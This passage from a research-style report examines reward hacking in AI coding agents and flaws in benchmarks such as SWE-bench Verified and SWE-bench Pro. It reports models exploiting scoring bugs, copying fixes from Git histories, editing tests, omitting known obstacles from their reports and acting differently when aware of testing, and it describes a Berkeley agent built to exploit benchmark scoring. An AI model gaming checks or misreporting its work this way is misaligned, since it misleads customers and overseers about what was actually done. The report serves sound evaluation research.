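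Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same message beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model's answers were then favourable to hacking, even under challenge, so a developer who checked only those answers would have concluded that the remedy worked. But after learning to hack, the model was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the others.

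Training a model to follow good principles only partly protects against reward hacking. Khursheed and colleagues taught GPT-OSS-20b a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. The model still learned to hack coding tasks, even when about a quarter of each training step rewarded following the constitution. But on the text tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, it hacked about half as often as the model without this training. Automated monitors caught a smaller share of its hacks on one of the two coding tests.

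Anthropic reports better results from its own experiment, in which alignment training environments substantially reduced reward hacking. The constitution practice consisted of single questions and answers, while the hacking took many coding steps. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that practising the rules in multi-step tasks might work better. The company could do this by including tasks with a broken refund tool and rewarding the agent for reporting the fault.

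## Audits, human review and behaviour outside training

In the experiments on exploitable tasks, researchers chose how to train a model and then studied the result. Researchers who study finished models don't control the training, but because these models do real work, they can compare an automated score with the judgment of somebody who wanted the work done.

Much of this evidence comes from SWE-bench. Each of its tasks is based on a reported bug, later fixed, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. Its repair succeeds if it passes two hidden sets of tests, one that fails without a fix and one that checks that the rest of the software still works. In 2024, OpenAI asked engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

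### Correct repairs that fail the tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those 500 tasks. OpenAI picked the ones that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description, and the remaining seven had other problems. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so a working repair that uses another name fails.

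OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated. If correct repairs always failed on those 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

Models also pass some of the flawed tasks, which is a separate problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the software version that introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some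 tasks.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which were then reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, investigator agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In the other, five human engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

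An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is narrower than "broken", which also includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete work. Without the tasks where that was the main flaw, OpenAI's two counts fall to 23% and 25%, close to the top of the independent audit's range.

The broken tasks also make the benchmark's high scores hard to explain. Frontier models reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. A lenient test could be the main flaw in up to 69 of those, which leaves at least 36 with a different main flaw, such as a requirement missing from the description. The agent review counted fewer broken tasks, and by its count the remainder is at least 26.

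A model can pass such a task by guessing well, remembering the original fix or finding it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

### High scores without the work

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from failures, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept bad work. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for this flaw by building an agent to exploit the scoring of eight influential agent benchmarks. Without solving a single task, the agent scored 100% or close to it on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop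 computer use.

The researchers blame poor isolation, meaning an agent can reach or influence the system that scores it. In a follow-up, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted past incidents into eight recurring kinds of flaw and used them to audit benchmarks systematically.

An agent built to cheat shows that a benchmark can be cheated, but not that any published score came from cheating. However, models that weren't built to cheat have done similar things. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies, so they apparently understood that the users didn't want this. Buntz reports that METR found reward hacking in 100% of attempts on certain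 machine-learning research tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

According to CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, two thirds of the reinforcement learning environments that Xiaomi released for its MiMo-V2.6 models leaked solutions through Git logs, which record the changes to a software project. If developers build a task from a real bug fix and leave the later history in place, the agent can look up the fix and copy it.

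The two-thirds figure needs confirmation. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking partners and funding to audit such environments, and their post doesn't explain how the leaks were counted, though it links to an article by the evaluation company Vals AI on reward hacking in MiMo. A leak also does no harm until an agent uses it, and agents seldom used the solutions planted in AppWorld. But reinforcement learning could quickly make such use more common by rewarding the few attempts that rely on a leaked solution.

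### When the held-out test has the same flaw

Held-out evaluation can miss this kind of cheating if the new tasks have the same weakness as the old ones.

Suppose an agent can repair half of all real software faults. It trains in environments where the Git logs leak the answer, and it learns to copy the answer whenever there is one but gets no better at repairing software. If 40% of the held-out tasks also leak, its score rises from 50% to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, even though the developers kept the training and test tasks strictly apart. The agent still has a 50% chance of fixing a customer's new fault, because there is no answer to copy.

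More tests of the same kind may do little to catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for instance by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into their code. It compared several ways of detecting the cheating and checked the results against human review. An LLM judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and held-out test cases improved detection only minimally.

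Tests that reject correct work lower scores and can shrink the differences between agents. Suppose the tests for 16.4% of tasks reject every correct repair, and each agent would otherwise succeed equally often on all tasks. A true success rate of 60% is then measured as about 50%, and an improvement of 5 points as 4.2, but the ranking of agents stays the same. The ranking can change if a weaker model remembers the function names the tests require and a stronger one doesn't.

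Comparisons between agents trained from the same starting model are safer, because the agents begin with the same memorised material and face the same flawed tests. Envs-FORGE, for example, raised its agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.7 points, or about 18 tasks. That gain could well be real even though the agent's score of 77.1% is a poor estimate of the share of faults it would repair for a customer.

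### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Researchers can estimate the gap between proxy and real success by having an automated grader and a person assess the same work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts, with a 95% margin of error of 19 points.

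METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found none ready to merge into the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. If reviewers normally accepted half of all passing code, they would still reject all four about 6% of the time. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation below the project's standard, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish these four, about a third of the time the original work took, so even unacceptable submissions could still have been useful.

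METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study with better reviewers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

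The maintainers didn't know which changes came from an AI, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still 24.2 points higher than their acceptance rates on average (standard error 2.7). Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. The two differences and the 68% baseline are enough to recover the approximate averages:

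| Average over the five models | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the automated tests | 57% |
| Maintainers would merge | 22% |
| Maintainers would merge, adjusted for the human baseline | 33% |

The same attempts receive both scores, so the gap comes entirely from reward error, not task mismatch. On the adjusted figures, 24 of every 67 unacceptable attempts passed the tests, a false-pass rate of 36%, compared with 20% for the judge in the company's earlier example.

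The size of the gap depends on the adjustment. With only 47 human fixes, the baseline could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also treats the rejected human fixes as good work. If some were faulty, the adjustment overstates how well the models did.

METR counted every attempt that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject. In a small check, maintainers accepted a failing submission on one of 27 tasks. But METR hadn't chosen those tasks at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that correct work fails the tests more often than that. If maintainers would merge a tenth of the failing attempts, the adjusted gap would shrink by about 6 points.

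The gap also varied from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the data don't show whether its larger gap was due to the project's standards or the reviewer's strictness.

Some of the maintainers' objections concerned style, which a customer might never notice. Others were that the code didn't fix the reported fault or that it broke something else. Even when METR counted any change that was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores.

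### Time horizons and cheating

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The choice of grader affects the horizon even more. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR considers these estimates unstable because most of the tasks are similar in length, but it is confident that grading by the tests greatly overstates the horizon.

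Cheating creates a similar problem on METR's own tasks. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures cannot be used to measure the model's ability.

A simple example shows why the estimate can move so far. Suppose a model honestly completes 40% of its attempts at 20-hour tasks, cheats on 30% and fails the other 30%. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40% and its horizon is below 20 hours. The rate rises to 70% if cheating counts as success, or 57% if the attempts that involved cheating are discarded, and either rate puts the horizon above 20 hours.

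None of these choices measures the model's honest ability, because nobody can tell from an attempt that ended in cheating what would have happened otherwise. The company should count cheating as failure, since a customer gets no refund when the agent only pretends to issue one. Someone assessing how dangerous a model could be might reasonably worry about the higher numbers.

METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

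### How often different models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for many current models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these figures from 25 test scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
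| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself. It is also developing new safety tests with Nvidia, but nothing in Nvidia's poor results suggests that the partnership influenced the rankings.

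Each model must have made several attempts per scenario, since one attempt at each of 25 scenarios could only give rates that are multiples of 4%. But repeated attempts don't make the scenarios more varied. If a model tends either always or never to cheat in a given scenario, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, and a rate of 4% has a standard error of about 4 points. The gap between the Claude models and Grok is far too large to be chance, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models could easily be due to chance.

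A low rate may also partly reflect a model recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Such omissions could matter as much to the company as cheating, because an agent that doesn't mention a failed refund leaves the customer believing that the money is coming.

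If the company plans to build its agent on one of these models, it can still use the tracker to choose one that cheats in 4% of such scenarios over one that cheats in half of them. The company's own training could then raise or lower that rate.

### Explanations other than proxy training

Automated scores and useful work diverge in these studies, but training on a proxy reward may not be the reason, and some of the divergence would exist without any training. Maintainers rejected about a third of the original human fixes, even though all of them passed every test. Tests written to check one repair don't measure whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions, whoever wrote it.

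The agents' changes were also more likely to be rejected because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can normally revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. If a sentence about the project's standards is enough to improve the code, the agent could already write better code but hadn't been told what the project required.

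In METR's 2025 study, faults in documentation and formatting were about as common in submissions that failed the tests as in those that passed. An agent that had learned to sacrifice quality to pass tests might have more of these faults in its passing submissions. But only four submissions passed, so the comparison could have missed a large difference.

The trend across models comes closest to being evidence about training. Test scores in the 2026 study rose faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. Developers have increasingly trained models against automated tests, and we would expect the gap to widen if that training taught models to pass tests more than to write good code. But when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. Successive models also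 differ in size, training data and much else.

Gray Swan's rates are also hard to trace to a cause. A model may cheat often because it trained in more exploitable environments, because it had less safety training, or because it is worse at solving the tasks honestly. The controlled experiments show that exploitable tasks can teach a model to cheat, but they can't show which models on the market learned to cheat that way.

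Developers could settle much of this with models they already have. They could give the same tasks and instructions to versions of a model from just before and after reinforcement learning, then have maintainers review the work without knowing which version produced it. If the share of attempts that passed the tests rose by 20 percentage points and the share that maintainers would accept rose by 5, training would have widened the gap between the two measures. The company could run the same comparison on its own agent by mixing the two versions' attempts at real requests and asking its staff to grade them.
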